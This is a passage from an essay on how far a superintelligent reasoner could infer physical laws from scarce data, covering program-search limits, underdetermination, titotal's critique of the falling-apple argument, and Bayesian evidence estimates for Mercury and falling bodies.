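Descartes had the means to find the correct collision rules, work out what his own rules predicted, and test those predictions. The correct rules fit on a few lines, and Huygens found them in the 1650s with pen and paper. Working out a prediction from Descartes's rules takes one multiplication and one division, and testing it takes two balls and some thread. More computing power would only have produced his wrong predictions faster. The case for more computing power is slightly better for his planetary theory, because nobody in 1644 could calculate how a whirlpool of fine matter flows. Even there, Newton's short objection from Kepler's laws was enough to refute the theory.

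Kelvin was stuck on derivations such as getting an element's spectrum from a knot in the ether. With a modern computer, he could have simulated his vortex rings and compared their vibrations with spectral lines already measured. Atoms are not vortices, so the spectra would not have matched, and the theory would probably have been abandoned in the 1870s instead of fading away around 1890.

Eddington would have been worse off with a computer, because he already found it too easy to produce candidate formulas. The 1989 value of the inverse fine-structure constant that Good quotes has about 27 bits of precision. If meaningless formulas give results spread evenly between 0 and 137, each has about one chance in 2²⁷ of hitting that value. A machine that tried 2⁴⁰ of them, about a trillion, would produce about 8,000 accidental matches on average, and only more precise measurements would reduce that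 number.

Einstein's thirty years of work on a unified theory are harder to classify, because he could have had a computer and still failed. With one, he might have found in weeks, instead of several years, that his last version went wrong for charged particles. He would then have moved on to another theory of the same kind, with the same few facts to guide him. The theory that eventually unified electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force depends on the fact that the weak force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. Physicists discovered this in 1957, two years after Einstein's death.

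Theorists today are similarly short of data. In the 1990s, Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh estimated in *Seeking inspiration from the Standard Model in order to go beyond it* how much information the Standard Model of particle physics leaves unexplained. They counted the measured digits of its constants and the choices built into its structure, and got about 200 bits. They judged a new theory by how many of those bits it explains, minus the number needed to define it. One proposal of the time seemed to explain 30 bits, since it derived 13 constants from 7. After deducting the choices that had gone into the fit, they put the gain at about 4. Their total is a lower estimate, and it grows as measurements improve. But however much computing power theorists have, 200 bits of unexplained information can give a new theory at most 200 bits of support.

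General relativity is the strongest case for more computing, because further calculation could have exposed the mistakes that kept Einstein from the right equations. Software for the geometry of curved spaces does such calculations in minutes, and the data on Mercury had already been published. More computing might have saved him most of three years.

### How far can blind search go?

In all these cases a person had already chosen what kind of theory to consider. A machine that infers physics from very little data would have to find its own candidates, and the crudest way is to try every program in order of length. There are 2^*L* programs of length *L*, so trying them all takes at least 2^*L* steps, and each extra bit doubles the number of programs.

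In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how many operations the observable universe could have performed in its whole history. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy *E* to about 2*E*/π*ħ* elementary operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. Applied to all the matter in the observable universe, this limit gives a total of roughly (*t*/*t*ₚ)², where *t* is the age of the universe and *t*ₚ is the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. That is about 10¹²⁰ operations, or 2³⁹⁹. If the whole universe had done nothing since the Big Bang but try programs in order of length, at one operation each, it would only now have reached the 398-bit ones. Exhaustive search is therefore limited to programs of just under 400 bits, or 50 bytes.

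Estimates of the length of the known laws vary widely. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky suggests 500 bits for the program that would generate our universe, but only as a placeholder. Hutter guesses that a naive program for the Standard Model plus gravity would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest might be a tenth of that.

| Length of program | What the length corresponds to | Steps to try every program |
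|---|---|---|
| 103 bits | two years' work by all the world's computers around 2001, on Lloyd's generous estimate | 10³¹ |
| 399 bits | the observable universe's work so far | 10¹²⁰ |
| 500 bits | Yudkowsky's figure for the laws of physics | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 16,000 bits | Hutter's guess at the shortest program | 10⁴⁸¹⁶ |

Searching for even a 500-bit program would take some 10³⁰ universes' worth of computation. A quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm needs only about the square root of the number of steps, which would raise the limit to about 800 bits. Other corrections lower it. If each program takes a billion steps to produce a prediction, the limit falls by 30 bits. The program must also include bridge rules before anyone can compare its output with a video, and these may be much longer than the laws. The 200 bits that Nielsen and colleagues count would fit under the limit, but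 only because they take quantum field theory for granted. They say that explaining it from scratch to a layman or an alien would take a huge amount of text.

Blind search works when the target is short. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram recalls looking in 2000 for the simplest axiom from which all of elementary logic follows. The simplest system then known used nine operations. He had a computer go through the possibilities in order and found a single axiom with six, which he says he could never have constructed himself. That axiom takes well under 50 bits to write down.

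Blind search takes so many attempts for longer targets because a near miss doesn't show where to look next. Suppose a theory has 20 unknown constants of 10 bits each. Trying every combination takes 2²⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10⁶⁰. If a separate experiment is designed to isolate each constant, 20 × 1,024 attempts are enough, or about 20,000. Physicists measured the constants of the Standard Model in roughly this way.

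### Levin search and the need for a guide

Another problem with plain enumeration is that some programs never stop. In the 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin found a way around this, which *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes. The searcher sets a time budget *T*, runs every program of length ℓ for at most *T* × 2^(−ℓ) steps, and checks any answers. If none is right, the searcher raises the budget and starts again. With a budget of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. An endless program can't hold up the others, and a program ten bits longer than another still finishes first in this search if it runs more than about a thousand times faster.

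Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound on the total time:

total time ≤ 2^ℓ × (time for the right program to run + time to check its answer)

The searcher need not know anything about the right program in advance, but the search time still includes the factor of 2^ℓ. Finding a 300-bit law that reproduces the data in a million steps would take about 2³²⁰ steps, or 10⁹⁶. Hutter's time-bounded version of an ideal agent is superior to any agent limited to *t* steps and ℓ bits, but it also needs on the order of *t* × 2^ℓ steps to run.

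Hutter's algorithm in the 2002 paper removes the factor. It solves any well-defined problem at most about five times more slowly than the fastest program that provably solves it, but it also adds a fixed amount of running time that is exponential in the length of the proof. Hutter says the result does not help at all with poorly specified problems. Finding the true laws of nature is one of those, since nobody can write down a formal test that only the true laws would pass.

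The practical way to shorten the search is to assign different probabilities to programs of the same length. *The New AI* describes a form of Levin search in which each program gets time in proportion to its probability *P*, and the searcher adjusts *P* after solving a problem so that the next search starts with better probabilities. The search time is then the right program's running time divided by its probability. If a 500-bit law has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and each trial takes a million steps, the search needs about 10²⁴ steps, which a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second could finish in two weeks.

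Such a guide has to contain a lot of information. Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of some programs lowers that of others, and moving the right one from 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁶⁰ takes 440 bits. Those bits could come from a library of earlier physics, from the evolutionary history that shaped a mind, or from luck. Reasoning can rule out whole families of theories without new data by showing that they contradict accepted facts, as Lovelock's theorem does for equations of gravity. But those facts came from two centuries of astronomy and laboratory work. The failed theorists also had guides. Kelvin's analogy with smoke rings greatly narrowed his search, but it excluded the correct theory.

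Finding a law can be hard even with plentiful data. In *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010) considered an experimenter who has perfect snapshots of how a system evolves and wants an equation of motion that would produce them. The snapshots are like photographs of many spinning wheels, which show where each wheel is but not how many full turns it has made since the last photograph. Only some combinations of full turns give a valid equation of motion, and Cubitt and colleagues showed that deciding whether any combination does is NP-hard. A method that is fast in every case therefore exists only if P = NP, which is unproven and which most experts doubt.

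Here computation would be the obstacle even with complete data. But the result concerns the worst case among systems with many parts, and the paper's method works for small ones. According to the paper, other considerations may also simplify the equations of fundamental theories. The result therefore doesn't show that general relativity was hard to find for this reason.

A searcher also can't know when to stop. *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program of length ℓ could work out the length of the shortest description of any number. With a little more code, it could count upwards to the first number whose shortest description is longer than ℓ plus a billion, and print that number. But this longer program would itself be a description of the number, and much shorter than ℓ plus a billion. So the original program can't exist, and physicists who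 had found the most concise theory of everything would have no general way to confirm it.

### What reasoning achieved in mathematics in 2026

Mathematical results in 2026 showed how much a large amount of guided reasoning can do without observation. The Decoder (2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, discussed a counterexample found with the AI model Fable, which shows that a long-standing conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had worked it out with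 Anthropic's AI model Claude and written it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Checking these results is far easier than finding them. One independent program checked the full Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, 17 million lines of code, in 27 minutes and 42 seconds (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Finding the proof took months of expert-guided work, according to press coverage summarised in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. So these were well-guided searches. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards combining two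 ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the finish (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". In mathematics, a reasoner can run the test by thinking. Each proof it checks gives it a reliable new fact to guide its next search, so it never has to stop for lack of observations.

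Physics is different because a consistent theory may still be false of this world. Sutherland's checks show that the Riemann proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, but in physics the axioms themselves are in doubt. A machine could derive from Newton's law, with every step checked, how fast Mercury's orbit should turn, and the observed rate would still differ by 43 arcseconds a century. It could prove theorems about general relativity just as rigorously, and neither set of proofs would show which theory describes the solar system.

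These results still give a defender considerable support. A superintelligent reasoner would find candidate theories and derive their predictions better than any of the theorists who failed, and it would be unlikely to repeat Einstein's false uniqueness proof. It would also not have to wait for someone like Riemann to develop the mathematics of curved space. Its advantage would be greatest where the decisive data already existed but nobody had combined them with the right theory, as with Mercury's orbit between 1913 and 1915.

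### Having a law without its consequences

Someone who knows the right law may still be unable to work out what follows from it. Physicists have had the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow since the 1840s, but mathematicians could not settle whether smooth flows always stay smooth. OpenAI released a solution to this problem in September 2026, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November. More reasoning helps with questions like that, but other consequences of known laws may be out of reach for any reasoner.

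Chaos is one limit on prediction, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system's state grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the weather as an example. Simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. More precise measurements extend the forecast only logarithmically. If the error grew tenfold every three days, for example, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would add nine days. Precision also has a limit, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, which chaos can amplify until it affects things we can see.

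Wolfram's reason is computational irreducibility. He argues that many systems perform computations as sophisticated as any a scientist could do, so the only way to find out what they will do is to simulate every step. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. It predicted the simple parts but usually got the details of the complicated parts wrong. This result is weak evidence about superintelligence, since the network was tiny by current standards. His general principle is also a conjecture, though plausible for many systems.

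Neither limit does much to stop a reasoner from finding the laws. In Wolfram's simplest automata, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Eight bits specify the rule, so there are only 256 rules to try, and a few rows of the pattern are usually enough to identify the right one. But some of these rules produce patterns that look random, and predicting a distant row may take as much work as computing every row before it.

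*Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe* makes a similar point about the final laws of physics, which would be too short to explain everything. In quantum mechanics they would give probabilities, and much of what we see depends on how chance events turned out.

Both arguments allow for some useful prediction. Heninger and Johnson accept that the long-run statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed. Wolfram holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many pockets where shortcuts exist, and that scientists have mostly worked in those. Short forecasts can also be enough to control a system. A pilot can't predict the next hour of turbulence, but can land the plane by correcting its course every few seconds.

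## What can no reasoner learn from the data it has?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a customer who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. A shopkeeper who sees only the total knows that she didn't buy six oranges, but can't tell whether she bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Neither greater intelligence nor a thousand copies of that total would help the shopkeeper find out. More computing power helps only when the data contain the answer and someone still has to work it out.

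*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist's reply to the apple passage, calls the most that anyone could conclude from given data the "maximum inference". It distinguishes this limit from how much a real machine could infer in a reasonable time. The author is willing to grant for the sake of argument that three frames of an apple contain the theory of gravity, but still doubts that a machine with no prior knowledge could extract it.

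### Four ways for data to fall short

Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws predict the same relative motions if everything drifts together at a steady speed. No possible observation separates the two versions, so the likelihood ratio between them is always one. In the 1920s, Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs rewrote Newton's theory of gravity as a theory of curved spacetime that predicts the same motions, so even a complete record of every motion in a Newtonian world would not settle whether gravity there is a force or a curvature. A reasoner would have to rely on its prior, or decide that the two versions are one theory in different words.

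Other theories agree on the data collected so far but make different predictions about data not yet collected. The particle and wave theories of light both explained why a beam bends when it enters water, but the particle theory implied that light speeds up in water, and the wave theory that it slows down. More measurements of bent beams would have given no information about which theory was right. Measuring the speed of light in water could distinguish them, but nobody could do this until 1850, when Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water than in air.

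A real effect can also be too small for an instrument to detect without many measurements. If a bathroom scale has a random error of 100 grams, a one-gram coin changes the reading by a hundredth of the error. By the formula for bits per measurement, collecting 200 bits of evidence that the coin is there would take about 2.8 million independent weighings.

Finally, an unknown quantity can change the data in the same way as the effect being measured. If the person on the scale may have taken a sip of water, no number of weighings will show whether the coin or the water added the extra gram.

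| Obstacle | Example | More of the same data | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories agree on every possible observation | Newton's universe at rest or drifting steadily | No help | Nothing observable |
| Theories agree on the data so far | Particles or waves, judged by how light bends | No help | An observation on which they differ |
| Effect too small for the instrument | Relativity in the fall of an apple | Helps if errors are independent, but may take far too long | A better instrument or a larger effect |
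| Unknown quantity mimics the effect | An unseen planet near Mercury | No help | Measuring the unknown quantity separately |

Some cases in cosmology combine several of these obstacles. In *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, Wolf and Read (2025) discuss two models of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. In both models, dark energy is a field that changes slowly and can have changed only a little so far. In the far future, one model's universe collapses, while in the other the acceleration ends peacefully. But the leading terms of the two models are identical over the small range the field has covered, so however precise the measurements become, a theorist can adjust one model until the difference in their predictions is too small to detect. Wolf and Read call this permanent underdetermination, a term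 they take from Pitts. They think physicists can sometimes defuse the problem by believing only what the models have in common, but they still consider it a serious threat.

### titotal's case against the apple

Titotal interprets the apple passage as a claim about high probability, and most of the 2023 critique concerns effects that are too small for a webcam to detect or that other causes could mimic.

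titotal puts the gravitational force between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart at about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. During a one-metre fall, that force would move each apple about three trillionths of a metre towards the other, a small fraction of the width of an atom. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. Averaging over a vast number of videos might not isolate the effect of gravity, because two apples side by side change the flow of air around them, and the air could also draw them together slightly. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between heavy balls in the 1790s, he needed a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

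The webcam records two apples falling side by side at the same rate and not approaching each other. For a reasoner who has never heard of the Earth, titotal argues, this is evidence against the idea that masses attract. To keep the idea, the reasoner must suppose that there is an object outside the picture about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in it, with its centre six or seven orders of magnitude further away. Other explanations need no such object. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. Objects might have a hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground, or they might simply speed up unless something stops them. Even if masses do attract, the reasoner cannot learn from three frames how the force changes with distance.

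titotal accepts that the earliest frames are very informative. From two images in which the apple has turned a little, a machine might work out that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and a third image could show that the apple's speed is changing. But once the machine is confident that the acceleration is constant, the 21st frame tells it little that it could not already predict from the first 20. titotal compares this with photographing a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, where a 400-megapixel camera is hardly better than a toy one.

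titotal also reveals that the two pictures in the post, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer graphics, and that the software behind them used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that knows it might be looking at a simulation has to give some probability to any rule a programmer could have written. A reader added that the frames could come from an animation that follows no physics at all.

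The numbers are strong evidence against the high-probability reading, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the machine would merely keep general relativity on its list. titotal goes too far in writing that there is no reason to consider the theory at all. One rival explanation, that the apples are in an accelerating spaceship, even points towards it. Einstein began from the observation that things fall in such a spaceship just as they do on the ground, and he treated this as a clue about gravity. Two apples falling at the same rate are also weak evidence for the first condition he later placed on his theory.

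### What else is in the picture?

Commenters under the post objected that titotal had looked at the wrong part of the image, since the fall is a tiny share of the useful information in a real photograph. Shadows show where the light comes from and how wide its source is, drops of water on the apple bend the light from behind them, and bent grass shows something about how materials resist a load. One commenter suggested that the most likely route to relativity starts with light. The machine would infer Maxwell's equations from how light behaves, special relativity from those equations, and only then a theory of gravity.

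titotal answered that a webcam discards most of what this route needs. For each point it records the total light that passes through a red, a green and a blue filter, and the machine doesn't know which frequencies the filters let through, or even that light has a frequency. Infinitely many different spectra would produce the same three numbers. Another commenter, who had once worked out the contents of an unknown data file from its structure alone, thought that a machine would notice that the three channels measure the same kind of thing. If it could also rebuild the spectrum of sunlight, it might guess the law for how hot bodies glow. If it couldn't, the commenter expected the trail to stop there.

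Other replies concerned the prior. One commenter argued that apples and grass could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because matter that supports life needs a richer physics. A machine could therefore search for short sets of laws that would lead to living things and cameras, and quantum theory and general relativity would do well by that test. A second commenter asked why Newton's theory should be the default. An inverse-square attraction fits both theories, and to a mind that finds curved spaces as natural as flat ones, Einstein's equation might be about as simple as Newton's. titotal conceded that relativity may be the simpler theory for someone who knows everything Einstein knew in 1915. But three frames do not provide that knowledge, and the shortest account of the apple alone is a constant downward acceleration, simpler than either theory.

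These replies have some merit, because compact laws become more plausible as a reasoner has more kinds of things to explain. But the argument from life is very hard to use. The machine would have to work out whether each of many candidate laws leads to chemistry, plants and camera makers, and nobody knows how to do that even for the real laws. It would also have to rule out that someone drew the apple. So the commenters have shown that the frames could contain more evidence than titotal counts, but not that they contain enough to find general relativity.

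### How many bits are there in a fall?

Each measurement of the fall gives *d*² / (2*s*² ln 2) bits of evidence, where *d* is the difference between the predictions and *s* is the random error. Suppose the camera can locate the apple to within a millimetre.

A much easier question than relativity is whether gravity gets stronger towards the ground, as Newton's law implies, or is the same at every height. Over a fall of height *h*, the apple drops about *h*²/(3*R*) further under the inverse-square law than under a constant force, where *R* is the Earth's radius. For a one-metre fall, the difference is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ metres, or a twenty-thousandth of the measurement error.

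Relativity's effect is smaller still. Its corrections to Newton's theory near the Earth's surface are of the order of *GM*/(*Rc*²), where *G* is Newton's constant, *M* is the Earth's mass and *c* is the speed of light. This is a little under one part in a billion, so over a one-metre fall the difference is at most about a billionth of a metre. The evidence per measurement is then

(10⁻⁹)² / (2 × (10⁻³)² × ln 2) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹³ bits,

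and 200 bits would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ independent measurements. Even if every frame were an independent measurement of the full effect, a camera that took 30 frames a second would need about 300,000 years.

The detectable difference is even smaller, because almost all of the correction acts like a slight increase in the strength of gravity. The machine doesn't know the Earth's mass, so if it assumed Newtonian gravity, it would infer a slightly heavier Earth and fit the data just as well. The remainder depends on the apple's speed and height and is about two parts in 10¹⁶.

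| What the video would have to show | Difference over one metre | Bits per measurement | Measurements for 200 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity is stronger nearer the ground | 5 × 10⁻⁸ m | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| Relativity, with the Earth's mass known | 10⁻⁹ m | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Two apples attract each other | 3 × 10⁻¹² m | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Relativity, with the Earth's mass unknown | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ m | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁷ |

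Even the top row amounts to about a century of continuous video. All the rows assume that errors are independent, but in practice slight lens distortion or a draught in the room would swamp the effects long before the errors averaged out.

The table covers only what the apple's motion shows, so it doesn't refute the commenters who would start from light. It doesn't cover the prior either. It does show that if a machine came to favour general relativity after watching apples fall, their motion would have contributed practically nothing to that preference.

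A better instrument can reveal effects that were too small to detect before. In 2010, physicists in Colorado raised one atomic clock a third of a metre above another and found that the higher clock ran faster, as relativity predicts. The difference was about four parts in 10¹⁷, smaller than anything in the table, but their clocks were accurate enough to show it.

### Mercury and the missing planet

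Mercury's orbit was a far better source of evidence. Newton's theory and general relativity differ there by 43 arcseconds a century, more than eight times the error of about 5 in the observed figure of 45, and the formula gives

43² / (2 × 5² × ln 2) ≈ 53 bits.

That one figure summarised a great many observations of the planet, and it provided about as much evidence as 7 × 10¹³ measurements of a falling apple, at the more generous of the two rates for relativity.

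But the 53 bits count against Newton's theory only if the list of planets is complete. The unseen planet that Le Verrier proposed would have produced about the right advance if it had roughly Mercury's mass and orbited the Sun at about half Mercury's distance. Its mass and distance were unknown, so a Newtonian astronomer could choose them to fit almost any reported advance.

Bayesian reasoning penalizes this freedom, because a hypothesis that could have fitted many results gives each of them a low probability. Suppose that, before looking at Mercury, the astronomer thinks an unseen planet could cause any advance from 0 to 1,000 arcseconds a century with equal probability. The probability density at the observed 45 is then 1/1,000 per arcsecond. General relativity predicts 43, and with an error of 5 its density at 45 is about 0.074. The likelihood ratio is about 74 to one, or just over six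 bits. So Mercury's orbit gave relativity more than 50 bits of evidence over Newton's theory with only the known planets, but only about six over Newton's theory with one more planet. A reasoner who remembered Neptune could reasonably have started with odds higher than 74 to one in favor of the planet.

More precise measurements of Mercury would have helped only a little, because astronomers could have adjusted the mass of a hypothetical planet to fit them. They had to look for the planet itself, and they failed to find it. Measurements of starlight during the 1919 eclipse then tested relativity on an effect that an extra planet could not explain.

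### Why large things reveal little about small ones

Newton could find the law of gravity without knowing what apples are made of, because the details of atoms hardly affect how an apple falls. Physicists call this decoupling. They build it into effective field theories, which describe nature down to some distance and represent everything smaller by a few measured constants, plus corrections that shrink rapidly at larger distances.

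Fermi's theory of radioactive beta decay, one of the nuclear theories that Einstein left out of his unified equations, is a good example. In Fermi's theory four particles meet at a point, and a single constant sets how strongly they interact. Physicists later found that a heavy particle, the W boson, passes between them. If *M* is the mass of the W boson, *g* is the strength with which it couples to other particles and *q* is the energy exchanged, all in the same units, the strength of the interaction is proportional to

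*g*² / (*M*² − *q*²) = (*g*²/*M*²) × (1 + *q*²/*M*² + ...).

At low energies, the W boson's coupling *g* and mass *M* matter almost entirely through *g*²/*M*², which sets Fermi's constant, a number physicists have to measure anyway. Doubling both *g* and *M* leaves it unchanged. The next term could in principle distinguish these cases, but it is smaller than the first by roughly the square of the ratio of the decay's energy to the W boson's mass. A typical beta decay involves about one million electronvolts and the W boson's mass is about 80 billion, so the next term is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the first. An experiment with an error of one part in a thousand would get about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits from each measurement, so 200 bits would take some 10¹⁶ measurements.

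Probing shorter distances takes higher energies, and an intelligent reasoner can't get around that by thinking harder about low-energy results. The natural energy scale for quantum gravity is the Planck energy, about 10²⁸ electronvolts. The most powerful accelerator reaches about 10¹³ electronvolts, so quantum-gravity corrections that scale with the square of the ratio between these energies would be about one part in 10³⁰.

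There are exceptions, and a very good reasoner would learn more from them than people have. When the known particles make a process extremely rare, even a small contribution from something unknown would stand out. In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani argued that there must be a fourth quark because some decays were much rarer than expected. Their low-energy data happened to be sensitive to something heavier, which most data are not. Experimenters found the quark in 1974.

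Decoupling also helps inference from limited data. If every detail of atoms affected falling bodies, nobody could have found a law of gravity before finding the laws of atoms. A machine can therefore learn the laws for one scale from data at that scale. But it can't expect those data to determine the more fundamental laws, which a complete theory of physics would require.

### When noise hides the formula

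The apple and Mercury calculations compare theories that someone has already written down. A machine that searches for its own formulas has a harder task, and recent work has measured when it becomes impossible.

*Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a Bayesian program can recover a known formula from its values at random points, with random noise added. The program searched over possible formulas, using a prior based on how often operations such as addition and exponentials occur in a collection of real equations. For one formula and 100 data points, the true formula always came out as the most probable when the noise was below about 0.6, and almost never when it was above about 2. At the higher noise levels, trivial formulas such as a constant were rated more probable, because they describe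 the data almost as well and have a much higher prior.

The threshold follows from the same reasoning as the formula for bits. The true formula gains evidence over a constant with every data point, but it begins with a handicap because it is more complicated. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues find that the two break even at a noise level of approximately

*s* = √[ *Nv* / (2Δ + (*k* − 1) ln *N*) ].

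Here *N* is the number of data points, and *v* is the variance of the true formula's values, which measures how far the formula is from being constant. The handicap Δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two priors, and *k* is the number of adjustable constants in the true formula. The equation can be rearranged so that the total evidence, *Nv*/(2*s*²), equals the handicap plus a penalty for fitting the constants.

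Suppose a formula has a variance of one, three constants and a handicap of 20, so its prior is about two billionths of that of a model that predicts a constant value. With 1,000 data points, a machine could recover the formula from noise up to about 4.3 times as large as the signal. With 100,000 points, the limit rises to about 40. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so enough data would always recover the formula if the errors are independent.

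The researchers describe formulas above the threshold as unlearnable by any method, which is true for a reasoner who has only the data and that prior. No method can beat Bayesian reasoning on average over formulas drawn from the prior, but a reasoner with a better idea of what laws look like would start with a smaller handicap and could recover formulas from noisier data. If the handicap in the example fell from 20 to 5, the limit with 1,000 data points would rise from 4.3 to about 6.5. That improvement is modest, and no prior helps when the data don't distinguish the theories at all.

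Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, prove the optimistic half of this result, that the Bayesian method picks the true formula with a probability approaching one as data accumulate, provided that the formula's prior probability isn't zero. In their tests on a straight line, the method sometimes chose too simple a formula when the noise was high, but its predictions were then nearly as good as the true formula's. A standard search program instead fitted complicated curves to the noise. In the earlier experiments, several wrong formulas could be more probable near the threshold than either the true one or a constant, and predictions were worst there. *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (2026) raises the possibility that data too noisy to reveal a law might still reveal which variables it depends on, but leaves the question open.

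*Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that finding the best formula can require an enormous search even when a small data set is enough to identify it.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Existential Theory of Research*, separates the same problems in a simplified model of discovery, in which an experimenter measures fixed combinations of many possible causes, only a few of which are active. If 5 of 1,000 possible causes are active, the number of well-chosen measurements needed is roughly proportional to 5 × ln(1,000/5), or about 26, instead of 1,000. An assumption of simplicity can therefore replace data, but only if it is made in the right language. In the wrong language, almost every simple truth looks as though all 1,000 causes were active, and the assumption no longer reduces the number of measurements needed. Majumdar adds that no algorithm can tell apart two simple explanations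 that lead to the same measurements. His theorem mostly combines older results about worst cases, and real laws of nature rarely just add up causes, so it shows how discovery can fail but not how often it does.

### Do data ever settle a theory?

Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about how far data can settle a theory. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Duhem thought that physicists who cared enough about the particle theory of light could have made it agree with Foucault's experiment by changing other assumptions. Astronomers who proposed an undiscovered planet to explain unexpected motion were right about Uranus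 and wrong about Mercury. Duhem trusted the good sense of physicists to decide when to give up a hypothesis.

In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the idea from physics to all knowledge. He pictured beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. People can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs, and Quine allowed these to include even the laws of logic. Descartes made this kind of change when he blamed the surrounding air for the failure of his collision rules.

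Being able to save a theory from contrary evidence doesn't make it reasonable to do so. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) attacks the general claim that every theory has a rival equally well supported by all possible evidence. He thinks this claim rests on a crude idea of support, on which evidence equally supports every theory that implies it. The theory that the world began in 4004 BC complete with its fossils implies the same fossil record as ordinary geology. But nothing in the record points to 4004 BC rather than some other date, so the record doesn't support the two accounts equally. Bayesian reasoning can also divide blame more finely than Duhem supposed. When a hypothesis and a background assumption together make a false prediction, their combination is refuted, but the result may raise the probability of either one.

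Norton also doubts the examples philosophers use to show that equivalent rivals exist. If a proof that two theories always make the same predictions fits in a journal article, he argues, the theories must be so similar that they may be a single theory in two forms. Newton's universe at rest and his universe in steady motion, for example, differ only in a quantity that nobody can observe. *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) examines this way of dismissing rivals and traces one argument for using it in every case to Norton. Treating the rivals as one theory works well for Newton's universe, but it wouldn't work for Wolf and Read's two models of dark energy, since a universe that collapses is plainly not the same as one that doesn't.

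Norton's argument does little to support the hope of finding physics in three frames of video. He explicitly sets aside cases in which the data at hand happen to leave a theory undecided, and says that these certainly occur. The falling apple is such a case. A critic of the apple passage needs to claim only that these few frames underdetermine Newton's and Einstein's theories, not that every theory is underdetermined even by all possible data.

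The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues from history that today's theories probably have rivals nobody has conceived. He grants that scientists usually have better evidence for their current theory than for any rival they have thought of. But from Aristotle to Descartes, Newton and modern mechanics, he argues, the evidence that supported each theory also supported later ones that nobody had yet conceived. Several philosophers have criticised the inference, and Stanford accepts that history offers only fallible evidence for it.

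Stanford's argument is about abduction, where a superintelligence would have an advantage. An ideal reasoner that starts with every computable theory has no unconceived alternatives. But it would still need evidence to determine which theory is true. If Newton's contemporaries had also known general relativity, they could not have distinguished the two theories by observation, because the differences were too small for their instruments to detect. They would rightly have been less confident in Newton's theory, but they would have needed better measurements of Mercury to have evidence for Einstein's.

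### Which of the old failures were failures of data?

Descartes's collision rules, his vortex theory of planetary motion, and Einstein's *Entwurf* theory could each have been refuted with information that was already available or easy to get. Their failures are therefore not examples of what no reasoner could have learned from the data it had.

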